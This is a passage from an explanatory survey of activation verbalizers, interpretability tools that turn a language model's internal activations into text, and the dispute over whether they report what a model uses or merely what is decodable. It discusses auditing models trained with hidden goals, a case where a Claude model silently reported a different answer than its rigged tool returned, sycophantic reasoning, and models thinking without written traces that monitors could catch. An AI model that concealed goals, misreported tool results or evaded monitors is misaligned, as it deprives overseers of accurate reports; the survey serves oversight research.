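# Do activation verbalizers report what a language model uses, or only what can be decoded from it?

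## What activation verbalizers are and what is in dispute

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes a language model's internal numbers as input and produces ordinary text about them. Older tools for looking inside a model return vectors, graphs or scores, which a specialist then has to interpret. The model that the numbers come from is called the target model, and the verbalizer is usually a second copy of it, with or without extra training. Two research groups published methods like this in early 2024. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later method, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, already uses in its safety audits before releasing a model.

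Researchers disagree about what a verbalizer's output is evidence of. Suppose the output reads "the model suspects that this is a test". The target model may be acting on such a suspicion, or the suspicion may be encoded in its activations without affecting anything. The verbalizer may also have put the sentence together from a few clues and its own general knowledge. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present their verbalizer as a way to reveal what a model represents but does not say. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) suspect that much of the apparent success of earlier methods comes from the verbalizer recovering the text that the target model was reading and reasoning from that text.

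### The residual stream, layers and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. In between, it turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two working parts. Attention carries information from earlier token positions to later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, write this (leaving out a normalisation step) as

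$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has added its share. Follow the formula back to the start and $h_\ell$ turns out to be the original token vector plus everything that any component has added on the way up. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer and one token position.

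Attention lets the activation at a given token carry information from anywhere earlier in the text, but not from later. Every component adds its output to the same sum, so an activation mixes information that later layers will use with information that earlier layers have finished using. Barez and colleagues call the second kind "leftover" information. Much of the dispute over verbalizers is about which kind a given sentence in their output describes.

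### Patching an activation into a prompt

The simplest verbalizers need no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run the target model on some text and save an activation, such as the one at the word "CEO". They then run the model on an unrelated prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", which sets up a pattern of repeating each item. At a chosen layer of this second run, they replace the vector at the question mark with the saved activation. The model then completes the pattern with text based on that vector. A different second prompt can elicit different content. For example, "Tell me facts about X", with the activation in place of X, produces a description. The second run can also use a different model if some function maps the first model's vectors onto the second's.

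Separating the activation from its original text ensures that the second run gets nothing more from that text, but the later layers of that run can still add information that wasn't in the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues allow for this, and claim only to show what "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation".

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use a request in place of a pattern. Their prompt holds placeholder tokens followed by something like "Please repeat the previous message", and the activation replaces the placeholders at an early layer. They noticed that the model tends to run on. Given an activation for Mount Everest it may write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, and the second half of that sentence could come from the activation or simply from the model's habit of finishing sentences. So they score each word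 $t_i$ of the output by how much the activation $h$ raised its probability, given the prompt $I$ and the words already written:

$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

A score near zero for "tourist attraction" suggests that the verbalizer tends to produce the phrase regardless of the activation. A high score links the phrase to the activation but doesn't show whether the target model used that content.

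Both methods insert a mid-layer vector into the middle of a prompt, a kind of input the model never received in training. Chen and colleagues suppose that the model can interpret the vector because the residual stream keeps roughly one format across layers. Barez and colleagues warn that the model can distort or lose part of the vector's information because the input is unfamiliar. The obvious remedy is to train the model to interpret such vectors.

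### Training on questions and answers

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) turns reading activations into a supervised task. The researchers give the target model an instruction, such as to answer in a triumphant tone, followed by an ordinary user message, and record activations from a middle layer. Another language model writes questions and answers about the behaviour the instruction should produce, and the researchers know the right answers because they chose the instruction. A copy of the target model, called the decoder, receives the recorded activations at its lowest layer along with a question, and is trained to give the prepared answer.

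If the decoder sees the activations at the instruction's own tokens, it can take an easy shortcut and read the instruction off them nearly word for word. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore mask those positions and give the decoder only the activations from the message that follows, where information about the instruction remains because attention carried it forward.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widen the recipe. An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained to answer any question put to it about an activation. Its prompt gives the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, the method adds the target's activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at each placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

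$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Karvonen and colleagues train their oracle on about a million examples, using activations from a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way up the target model. Some examples are Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions, and others are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks. The rest ask the oracle to predict up to twenty tokens that came just before or just after the passage the activations come from. This last task needs no human labels, so it can draw on any amount of text. It also directly trains the oracle to recover the text near an activation, a skill it would need for text inversion, which means answering by reconstructing the input and reasoning from the reconstruction.

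An oracle normally reads the activations of the model it was copied from, or of fine-tuned versions of that model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) removes this restriction by training a small adapter that converts one model's activations into input for another. The paper calls the result a "representation readout", not a causal or mechanistic explanation.

### Training through reconstruction

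Question-and-answer training requires known answers, and nobody has them for what a frontier model is computing halfway through a reply. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doesn't need them. It consists of two language models, both built from the target model. The verbalizer receives a single activation, in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a short explanation. The reconstructor, a copy of the target cut off at the layer under study with a learned linear map on top, must reproduce the activation from that explanation alone. An explanation counts as good if the reconstructor's output is close to the original activation.

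Write $h$ for an activation drawn from a large body of text, $z$ for an explanation that the verbalizer AV samples for it, and $AR(z)$ for the reconstruction. The training loss is the average squared distance

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 \right]$$

Since a raw distance means little by itself, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

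$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructions give 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor scores 0 if it ignores the text and outputs the average.

Training that starts from plain copies fails, because the verbalizer has never seen an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a warm start. They cut text snippets off at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of each snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The summary prompt tells Claude to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, and to concentrate on what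 the model must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this "deliberately leads the witness". *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the same step as asking Claude to guess what a model might be thinking. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating Claude's guesses, made from the text, about what is happening inside the target.

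Reinforcement learning then takes over. One step goes roughly like this:

1. Draw a batch of activations from the target model and have the verbalizer sample several explanations for each.
2. Pass every explanation through the reconstructor and measure the squared error. The verbalizer's reward is that error with a minus sign (on a logarithmic scale in practice).
3. Adjust the verbalizer so that explanations with above-average reward for their activation become more likely. For open models Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO for this.
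4. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression, one gradient step towards the true activations.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words, and an error signal cannot pass back through a choice of words as it can through a layer of numbers. Training also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from its initial writing style. Explanations stay under 500 tokens, while many of the activations come from longer texts, so the verbalizer cannot just copy out the target's entire input.

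The loss does not require an explanation to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point this out, and rely on the warm start and the penalty to keep explanations readable. Šekrst and Geld (2026) base an objection on it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, and that a text can do that while misdescribing what the activation does.

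The other methods described here also don't reward a verbalizer more for reporting content that the target model acts on than for reporting content that it ignores. Question-and-answer training rewards agreement with facts about the text or the instructions, and patching uses no reward.

### Decodable and used

Content is *decodable* from an activation if a verbalizer or a probe (a small classifier trained to detect one chosen property) can recover it from that activation more accurately than a stated baseline. The choice of baseline determines how strong a claim of decodability is. A language model that reads only the input text is a much harder baseline to beat than a coin toss, and it is the one Li and colleagues care about. They call information *privileged* when an inspector can get it from internal states but not from black-box access such as prompting.

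Barez and colleagues also caution that a sufficiently flexible reader may calculate a property from other information in the activation, even if the activation doesn't encode that property in any interesting sense. A full language model is among the most flexible readers.

Content is *used* if changing it in the activation, and changing nothing else, changes a stated behaviour of the target model. In symbols, let $h$ be the activation at one layer and position, $h^{*}$ the same activation with only the content in question altered, and $B$ the behaviour. The content is used for $B$ when

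$$P(B \mid h) \neq P(B \mid h^{*})$$

with the rest of the run left to unfold as it will. "The model uses the user's nationality" is thus an incomplete sentence, since it names no behaviour, no layer and no token position.

Whether an activation can affect a model's reply depends on its layer and position. For a word in the middle of a user's message, later positions can still read the activation at a middle layer through attention, so editing it may change the reply. Above the last layer, the activation at that word is used only to predict the next word of the message, and this prediction goes unused because the user has already typed that word. Even if the user's nationality could be decoded from this final activation with perfect accuracy, editing the activation could not change the reply.

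The test is also better at showing use than at ruling it out. A changed reply shows use if the edit altered only the intended content, which is hard to achieve. An unchanged reply is much weaker evidence, since the model may hold a copy of that content at another position or reach the same answer in another way. Barez and colleagues make this point about experiments that delete information from activations.

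### Four ways to arrive at one sentence

An invented case shows how much these notions can differ. A user writes, "Can I stay in Lisbon for four months on just my passport? I'm packing now and my gran has already put a barmbrack in the suitcase." Barmbrack is an Irish fruit loaf. An auditor takes one activation from the target model, at the last token before the reply begins, and runs a verbalizer on it. The verbalizer outputs "The user is Irish."

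The target model may *use* that content. It has inferred that the user is Irish, the activation encodes this, and the reply depends on it. The model answers yes, but tells the user to register with the local authorities after three months. If a researcher changes the nationality in the activation to Canadian, the model instead answers that a stay beyond ninety days requires a visa.

The content can also be *present but unused*. If the user mentions the same gran and the same loaf but asks about the weather in Lisbon, the activation may carry "Irish" just as clearly, because the model routinely picks up such details. Changing it to "Canadian" would not change the forecast, even though nationality can determine the answer to a visa question.

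A third possibility is that the target model never inferred a nationality. It represented a grandmother and a fruit loaf, and replied that the answer depends on the passport. The activation encodes the loaf, and the verbalizer infers the nationality using information about Irish baking in its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the most worrying possibility for their own method is that the verbalizer makes inferences beyond what the activation encodes. In the extreme case, text inversion, the verbalizer recovers the whole message and does the reasoning afresh.

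Finally, the activation may contribute nothing to the claim. Perhaps the auditor asked an oracle "Is the user Irish?" and its training made "yes" the likelier answer to questions of that form. Or perhaps English-speaking visitors to Lisbon were often Irish in its training data. In either case, *the verbalizer's own knowledge or the wording of the question* produced the claim, and the verbalizer might have made the same claim when given an activation from a cookery forum. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that NLAs are less exposed to leading questions than oracles, because an NLA's prompt is always the same and suggests no particular answer. However, a fixed prompt doesn't prevent the verbalizer's own knowledge from producing the claim.

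The boundary between the last two is blurry. In an example from Li and colleagues, the verbalizer gets a person's name, Alice, from the activation and then supplies her country of origin from its own memory. Such a mixture matters because the target model did not supply the part the auditor is interested in. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between explanations that draw on the monitored model's processing and those that draw on the verbalizer's.

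Checking the sentence against the facts does not help, because the auditor wants to know about the model and the sentence, read literally, is about the user. If the user is Irish, the sentence is true however it came about. If the user is from Liverpool and only their gran is Irish, it is false however it came about. In the visa case, though, it would still be a correct report on the model, which treated a British traveller as Irish and gave bad advice as a result.

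### Why an auditor looking for a hidden goal should care

A hidden goal is an aim that a model learned in training and does not disclose. Auditors are interested in verbalizers because interpretability tools can, in Anthropic's words, surface "things the model knows but doesn't say". They practise on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw or secret. Anthropic's example is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one concealed motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe.

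A verbalizer might read an activation from one of those recipes and output "the model is trying to please the system that scores its answers". If the target uses that content, the auditor has found a cause. Removing it should take the chocolate out of the recipes, and the developers know what to train against. If the target contains the content but doesn't use it, the finding could be close to worthless. Any model trained on enough text about how AI companies train their systems may represent the idea of a scoring system, even if it has no hidden goal, and a developer who suppresses that idea doesn't remove the real cause.

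A verbalizer that does the inferring itself can mislead an auditor more easily, because its conclusion may well be right. A capable language model can work out why chocolate in an omelette is suspicious, but the auditor could have reached the same conclusion by showing the transcript to any good model. If the auditor already suspects a hidden goal from reading the recipes and treats the verbalizer's sentence as separate evidence from the model's activations, they count the same evidence twice. The wording of the question can also mislead, since "What is this model's hidden goal?" presupposes that there is one.

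Model organisms whose secret appears nowhere in the input text avoid part of this problem, because a verbalizer cannot recover the secret from the prompt. This is one reason Karvonen and colleagues chose them as the main test for activation oracles. But a verbalizer copied from the model being tested might still hold the secret in its own weights, since it inherits whatever the original learned in training.

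An NLA's explanations can all be accurate and still never mention a goal that the model has. The NLA reads only one layer, and it produces several hundred words per activation, so an auditor can read the explanations for only some of the positions in a long transcript. The goal may affect the model's output through another layer, or at a token the auditor didn't sample.

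## The case that verbalizers read the model's own state

Researchers who build verbalizers accept that a verbalizer can guess, but they argue that theirs have little to guess from. They also cite cases where other methods agreed with a verbalizer's report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this case for NLAs. Karvonen and colleagues make a related case for activation oracles, based on facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training.

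### One vector and no prompt

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model took a conversation for a safety test. The easiest method is to add a question to the end of the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model rereads the entire conversation before answering, so it may connect clues that it hadn't connected when it wrote its reply. They add that it may also answer dishonestly. An NLA's verbalizer gets one activation from the original run and no transcript, which they suspect makes it "structurally less able to make additional inferences". Since its reward is for reconstruction, it may also report content that a dishonest target model would conceal.

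However, a single activation can hold a good deal about a text. The warm-start summaries can be up to 200 words long, and training a verbalizer to write them from one activation would be pointless if that activation did not contain the gist of the passage. A verbalizer that has the gist can reason from it much as a reader of the prompt would. Limiting the verbalizer to one activation probably helps most with long transcripts, where the relevant clues are far apart and one activation is unlikely to hold them all.

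The 500-token limit on explanations has a similar scope. It rules out copying a longer context in full, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer with so few words may do better by describing the model's processing than by quoting. They still find some quoting, including whole sentences copied from the context. The limit also doesn't rule out copying a short prompt in full, such as the message about Lisbon and the barmbrack, which would fit into one explanation more than ten times.

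Their third argument is that the NLA's fixed prompt contains no leading question that could suggest an answer to the verbalizer. For this reason, they write, "unprompted outputs carry more evidential weight than prompted ones". They have some evidence that wording matters. In oracles they trained themselves, simple rewordings raised or lowered scores by up to ten percent, such as changing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" They trained these oracles with a minimal recipe on a single narrow dataset, which probably made them more sensitive to wording.

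An unprompted report can also contain something nobody thought to ask about. Oracles don't answer questions that researchers don't know to ask, and Anthropic's summary of the activation oracle research lists this as a weakness.

### Content that linear tools miss

Most older tools for reading activations are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

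Some content is out of reach for a weighted sum. Say an activation encodes two clues, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equal to 1 if the clue is present and 0 if not, and an auditor wants to know whether exactly one of them is present. A linear probe that sees only these two values computes

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

and answers yes when $s$ is positive. To answer correctly when neither clue is present, it needs $b \le 0$. To answer correctly when only one is present, it needs $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$. Adding these two inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b \ge 0$, so the probe also says yes when both clues are present, which is wrong. A language model can easily combine two clues in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that NLAs may "in principle" reach information that a model stores nonlinearly.

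Anthropic adds that a sentence can express more than a list of features from a fixed dictionary, and that an oracle could serve as a probe "on demand". A researcher would describe the property of interest instead of collecting labelled examples and training a new classifier.

A verbalizer that can combine two clues can do so whether or not the target model did. Anthropic concedes that oracles might be "too expressive" in this way. In its example, which resembles the barmbrack case, an oracle infers from scattered clues that a user is Irish when the target model has not. Probes and SAEs are less expressive, so they are less likely to make this mistake, but they also miss nonlinear content. A language model's greater expressiveness is therefore an advantage only for combinations that the target model has itself computed, and the verbalizer's output doesn't show which those are.

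### Facts that only the target model learned

Karvonen and colleagues try to exclude guessing with a test in which neither the prompt nor the oracle's training supplies the answer. The test is their own version of PersonaQA, which Li and colleagues devised to detect text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food and a favourite board game, generated 500 biographies and interviews for each person, and fine-tuned target models on these texts. They then gave a target model only "My name is" followed by one of the names, and had the oracle answer questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" from the model's activations.

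The oracle was trained on the model's activations from before the fine-tuning, so it had never encountered these people. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained copy of the model to about 14% for the fully trained oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%, although oracles with less varied training did about as well. Karvonen and colleagues also applied oracles to models that conceal a secret word, where the same reasoning holds.

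At 14% accuracy, the oracle was wrong about six times out of seven. Karvonen and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much of this knowledge the activations contain. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the activations may not encode the facts robustly. The result is still good evidence that some of the oracle's answers came from the activations, which a test with the answer in the prompt could not show.

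This is poor evidence about what the model uses. The model doesn't need to know the speaker's favourite food to reply to a bare introduction, and its reply may well be the same whatever food the activation encodes. An auditor also can't tell which answers are correct by how confident they sound, because Karvonen and colleagues didn't train the oracle to express uncertainty, and it frequently answers when its confidence is low.

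### English prompts and Russian replies

The best-known use of an NLA comes from the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over one conversation that ended in a Russian reply. The explanations described the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian even at tokens before that word. Attention carries information only forwards, so the word could not have affected the activations at those tokens.

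The researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. If it had switched to English, the early mentions of Russian would have looked like information that didn't affect the reply, or like something the verbalizer made up. The result shows that the Russian reply did not depend on the word "vodka". It leaves open whether the reply depended on what the NLA reported, because the researchers changed a word in the prompt and did not edit the inferred nationality in the activations.

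In a second check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the explanations named each language in five conversations, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the coming reply appeared persistently and well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The verbalizer was therefore not naming foreign languages indiscriminately, and the language of the reply could be decoded in advance, at least in these five cases. A comparison with a model that read only the prompts would show how easily the reply's language can be guessed from the text alone.

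The third check was a search of the training data. The early and persistent mentions led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated some foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such examples. Of the three checks, this one comes closest to showing that the model uses the information, though only indirectly. A model trained on these pairs has to predict a Russian response to an English prompt, and it can anticipate the language only by inferring the prompt's original language from the English text. Training would therefore reward the model for making the inference that the NLA reported and using it to determine the reply.

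But the same data leaves another explanation open. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically build the verbalizer from a snapshot of a Claude model taken at or soon after supervised fine-tuning, the stage where they suspected the faulty examples were used. If the verbalizer also learned from those examples, it may have acquired the same habit of inferring a Russian speaker from English text, and some of its mentions of Russian could be its own inference from the gist of the prompt. The diagnosis of the training data would be just as correct, but the NLA would have led to it partly because it had the same fault.

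A direct test of use would be to change "Russian" to "Korean" in the activation and check whether the reply changed language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make edits of this kind in other experiments, on planned rhymes and expected rewards.

### A tool result that the model ignored

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, automated tests showed that it sometimes disregarded surprising tool outputs. In the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examine, a user asks the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The correct answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions stated that users could not see tool outputs, for security reasons, but also that it must report results accurately. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

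An auditor could read this as harmless confidence in a correct sum or as a small act of deception. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and referred back to this stored answer when it wrote its reply. They also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer.

To check the first part, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly SAE features affect one particular output. The estimate uses gradients, which measure how much an output score $y$ would change if a feature's strength $a_i$ changed slightly. In the simplest version, the estimated effect of removing the feature altogether is

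$$\Delta y \approx -a_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

The graph contained features for "ends with 91" that were active across the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. These features show that the target model had already computed the answer. A verbalizer could have recovered the arithmetic problem from an activation, solved it, and attributed the result to the target model, but an SAE feature is much too simple to do the sum. The graph also gives evidence that the model used its precomputed answer. When the model produced its final answer, attention drew on both the precomputed answer and the tool's result, and the "ends in 91" feature outweighed the "ends in 92" feature.

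That is better evidence of use than anything in the language-switching case, because it concerns the effect of internal content on a stated behaviour. It is still an estimate, because a gradient describes small changes and removing a feature is a large one. A more direct test would be to replace the stored 491 with another number and observe the reply.

The graph does not support the references to deception in the same way, since the features that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe concern the two numbers. Because the references do not appear at the tokens before the answer, they conclude that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive. This is a reasonable reading, but it treats the absence of earlier references as evidence, and an NLA can fail to mention something that an activation encodes. The independent check confirmed the claim about arithmetic,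 but the claim about deception, which matters more to an auditor, rests on the NLA alone.

### Reports as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for recurring themes, and they give a specific claim more weight if it appears at several tokens, because explanations often get details wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an explanation that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. An auditor can catch such an error by checking the prompt, but has no equivalent way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

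Checking whether a claim recurs across tokens is an imperfect way to filter out errors. Activations at neighbouring tokens share much of their content, and the same verbalizer reads them all, so a mistaken inference at one token may well reappear at the next. Ten mentions of Russian are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent observations.

A verbalizer may infer more than the activation encodes. The researchers also concede that, unlike with a probe, they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation. Some content may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it.

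That leaves the workflow of the two case studies, in which the NLA suggests an explanation and a slower method tests it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues value NLAs for this because an audit usually begins with only a vague idea of why a model behaved as it did. They find it hard to think of a question to an oracle that would have revealed the early mentions of Russian.

This position is easier to defend than the claim that verbalizers read the model's state, because it doesn't need that claim to be true. The faulty training examples would have existed even if the NLA had named Russian by a lucky guess. Confirmed hypotheses are evidence about the tool only when its failures are counted too, and case studies picked for illustration don't provide that count. Researchers can calculate a success rate in the auditing game with the chocolate-loving model. But when a verbalizer reports that a model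 has an unspoken suspicion of being tested, an auditor has no ground truth to check the report against and has to decide how far to trust it.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of a complete account of how models work, which has proved difficult, and towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving tractable. The work is urgent partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which leaves less evidence in its text for a monitor to detect. However,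 the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

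## The case that verbalizers repeat the input and their own knowledge

Researchers can easily test whether a verbalizer adds anything to what an auditor could work out from the transcript. They give an ordinary language model the text that the target model was reading, without the activations, and ask it the same question. If the ordinary model does just as well, the verbalizer's correct answers are not evidence that it found anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues made this comparison on tasks that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work.

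### Answering without activations

In each task, the verbalizer must give a fact about something in the target's input. For example, the target is given "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the verbalizer must complete "The official currency of x", with the activations in place of x. The other five tasks are to name a food's country of origin, an athlete's sport, an athlete's playing position, the company behind a product and the constellation that contains a star. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens.

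Li and colleagues tested the trained verbalizer from *LatentQA*, which receives the activations at every token, and Patchscopes, which receives only one. They compared both with a text-only baseline, a chat model prompted with the input text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and reader, the baseline and the trained verbalizer both averaged 0.64 accuracy, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, the trained verbalizer 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

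The baseline and the verbalizer start from the same weights, so the verbalizer should have scored higher if the activations had supplied facts that the text did not. With Llama, it scored higher only on the two tasks about athletes (e.g. 0.84 against 0.76 for the sport), and it scored much lower on food. The scoring rule may also slightly favour the verbalizer, which has learned to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model often doesn't answer right away and can run past 20 tokens.

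The Patchscopes figure is less reliable. Its average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues reran the method with the computations in sequence instead of spread over several processors. They also give it many attempts at each question, by inserting the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and accepting a correct answer from any layer. Even so, Patchscopes scores below the model that just reads the text.

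Li and colleagues conclude that these tasks can reveal whether information about the input is lost as the target processes it. An auditor wants to know whether the target has added anything of its own, which the tasks can't reveal.

### Recovering the text

A verbalizer doesn't receive the input text, so it can answer from the text only if the text can be recovered from the activations. Li and colleagues tested this by training separate models, called inverters, on 8.8 million short passages to reconstruct each passage from its layer 15 activations.

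Given the activations at every token, the inverter reproduced new texts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. With a single activation, the best score was about 13. Reconstructions from a single activation tend to keep a sentence's structure but lose its details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

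Li and colleagues then gave the reconstructed texts, without any activations, to a Llama model and asked it the questions from the six tasks. Using reconstructions from all the activations, it averaged 0.64, the same as the trained verbalizer. The verbalizer scored 0.08 higher on each of the two athlete tasks, which may reflect extra information in the activations or just its briefer answers. Text inversion is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the verbalizer's score, although the experiment does not show that the verbalizer works this way.

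The case against Patchscopes is less complete. Llama averaged about 0.3 at best from single-activation reconstructions, while Patchscopes, with its many attempts, averaged 0.38. On constellations, Llama scored only 0.05, compared with 0.28 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes' average dropped to about 0.1 when Li and colleagues allowed it just one source layer and one destination layer.

### When the two models know different things

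For their third experiment, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, the dataset of invented people that Karvonen and colleagues later recreated. The procedure was much the same. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on texts about 72 people, then gave it only an introduction stating a person's name. Verbalizers that had not seen those texts reported the person's attributes.

The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the stereotypes that go with a name. The shuffled version deals the same attributes out at random, and the fantasy version invents both the names and the attributes. For country of origin, Llama models gave these accuracies:

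| Version | Example of what the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A text-only baseline is not a sufficient control, because a verbalizer can beat it just by being better at guessing. In the original version of the experiment, the trained verbalizer was right twice as often as the text-only model. That result alone would have suggested that the verbalizer had privileged information, but shuffling removed almost all of its accuracy.

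Li and colleagues also compared the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled target with the original, stereotypical attributes. For country of origin, 94% matched the stereotype and 3% matched what the target had learned. They take this as evidence that the verbalizer was answering from its own knowledge. But the target also began as a Llama model, and fine-tuning may not have erased its association between "Mohammad Aziz" and Pakistan. The verbalizer could have read that association from the activations and still scored almost zero.

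The fantasy version avoids this problem, because no model associates anything with Gravos Brixuna before fine-tuning. Both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes, although the target could complete between 50% and 92% of the facts when prompted for them directly, which shows that the facts were in its weights. It is less clear whether the target also recalls someone's country and favourite sport when it merely reads their name. If it doesn't, even a perfect verbalizer would score zero.

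Li and colleagues then varied the verbalizer's training data. They made a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and trained the verbalizer on 160 of them. On the other 40, who were only in the target's training data, the trained verbalizer now averaged 0.24. They also tried the reverse, with a verbalizer trained on the fantasy world and a target that was not. The verbalizer averaged 0.27, although a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero because the target had no information about the fantasy world to report.

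The two tests used different sets of people, so their averages are not strictly comparable. Still, if a verbalizer scores about as well when the target lacks the knowledge being tested, there is little reason to believe it was reading that knowledge from the target in the first test. With ten or fewer possible answers, guessing alone would be right at least a tenth of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that verbalizers may have to be trained on the same data as their targets, but an auditor who is looking for something unknown can't arrange that.

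These experiments all used models with 8 billion parameters and verbalizers older than activation oracles and NLAs, so they don't show how well newer verbalizers, with broader training or larger models, would do.

### Oracles that paraphrase nearby text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* applies this objection to activation oracles. More than half of an oracle's training examples ask it to predict words near an activation, which makes it good at text inversion, or recovering the input text from activations. Suppose a model is solving a modular arithmetic problem and is about to abandon its approach, and the oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The oracle may have detected the uncertainty, or it may have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" and added the uncertainty because models are often uncertain partway through a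 problem.

The researchers tested the publicly released oracles for the Qwen3 models on tasks where recovering nearby text doesn't help. One task tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It used questions on which the target changed its answer from A to B after the user hinted at a preference for B. The target then wrote reasoning that supported B and never mentioned the user. The oracle received activations from this reasoning and had to distinguish these sycophantic cases from honest ones.

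They scored it by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{sycophantic}} > s_{\text{honest}})$$

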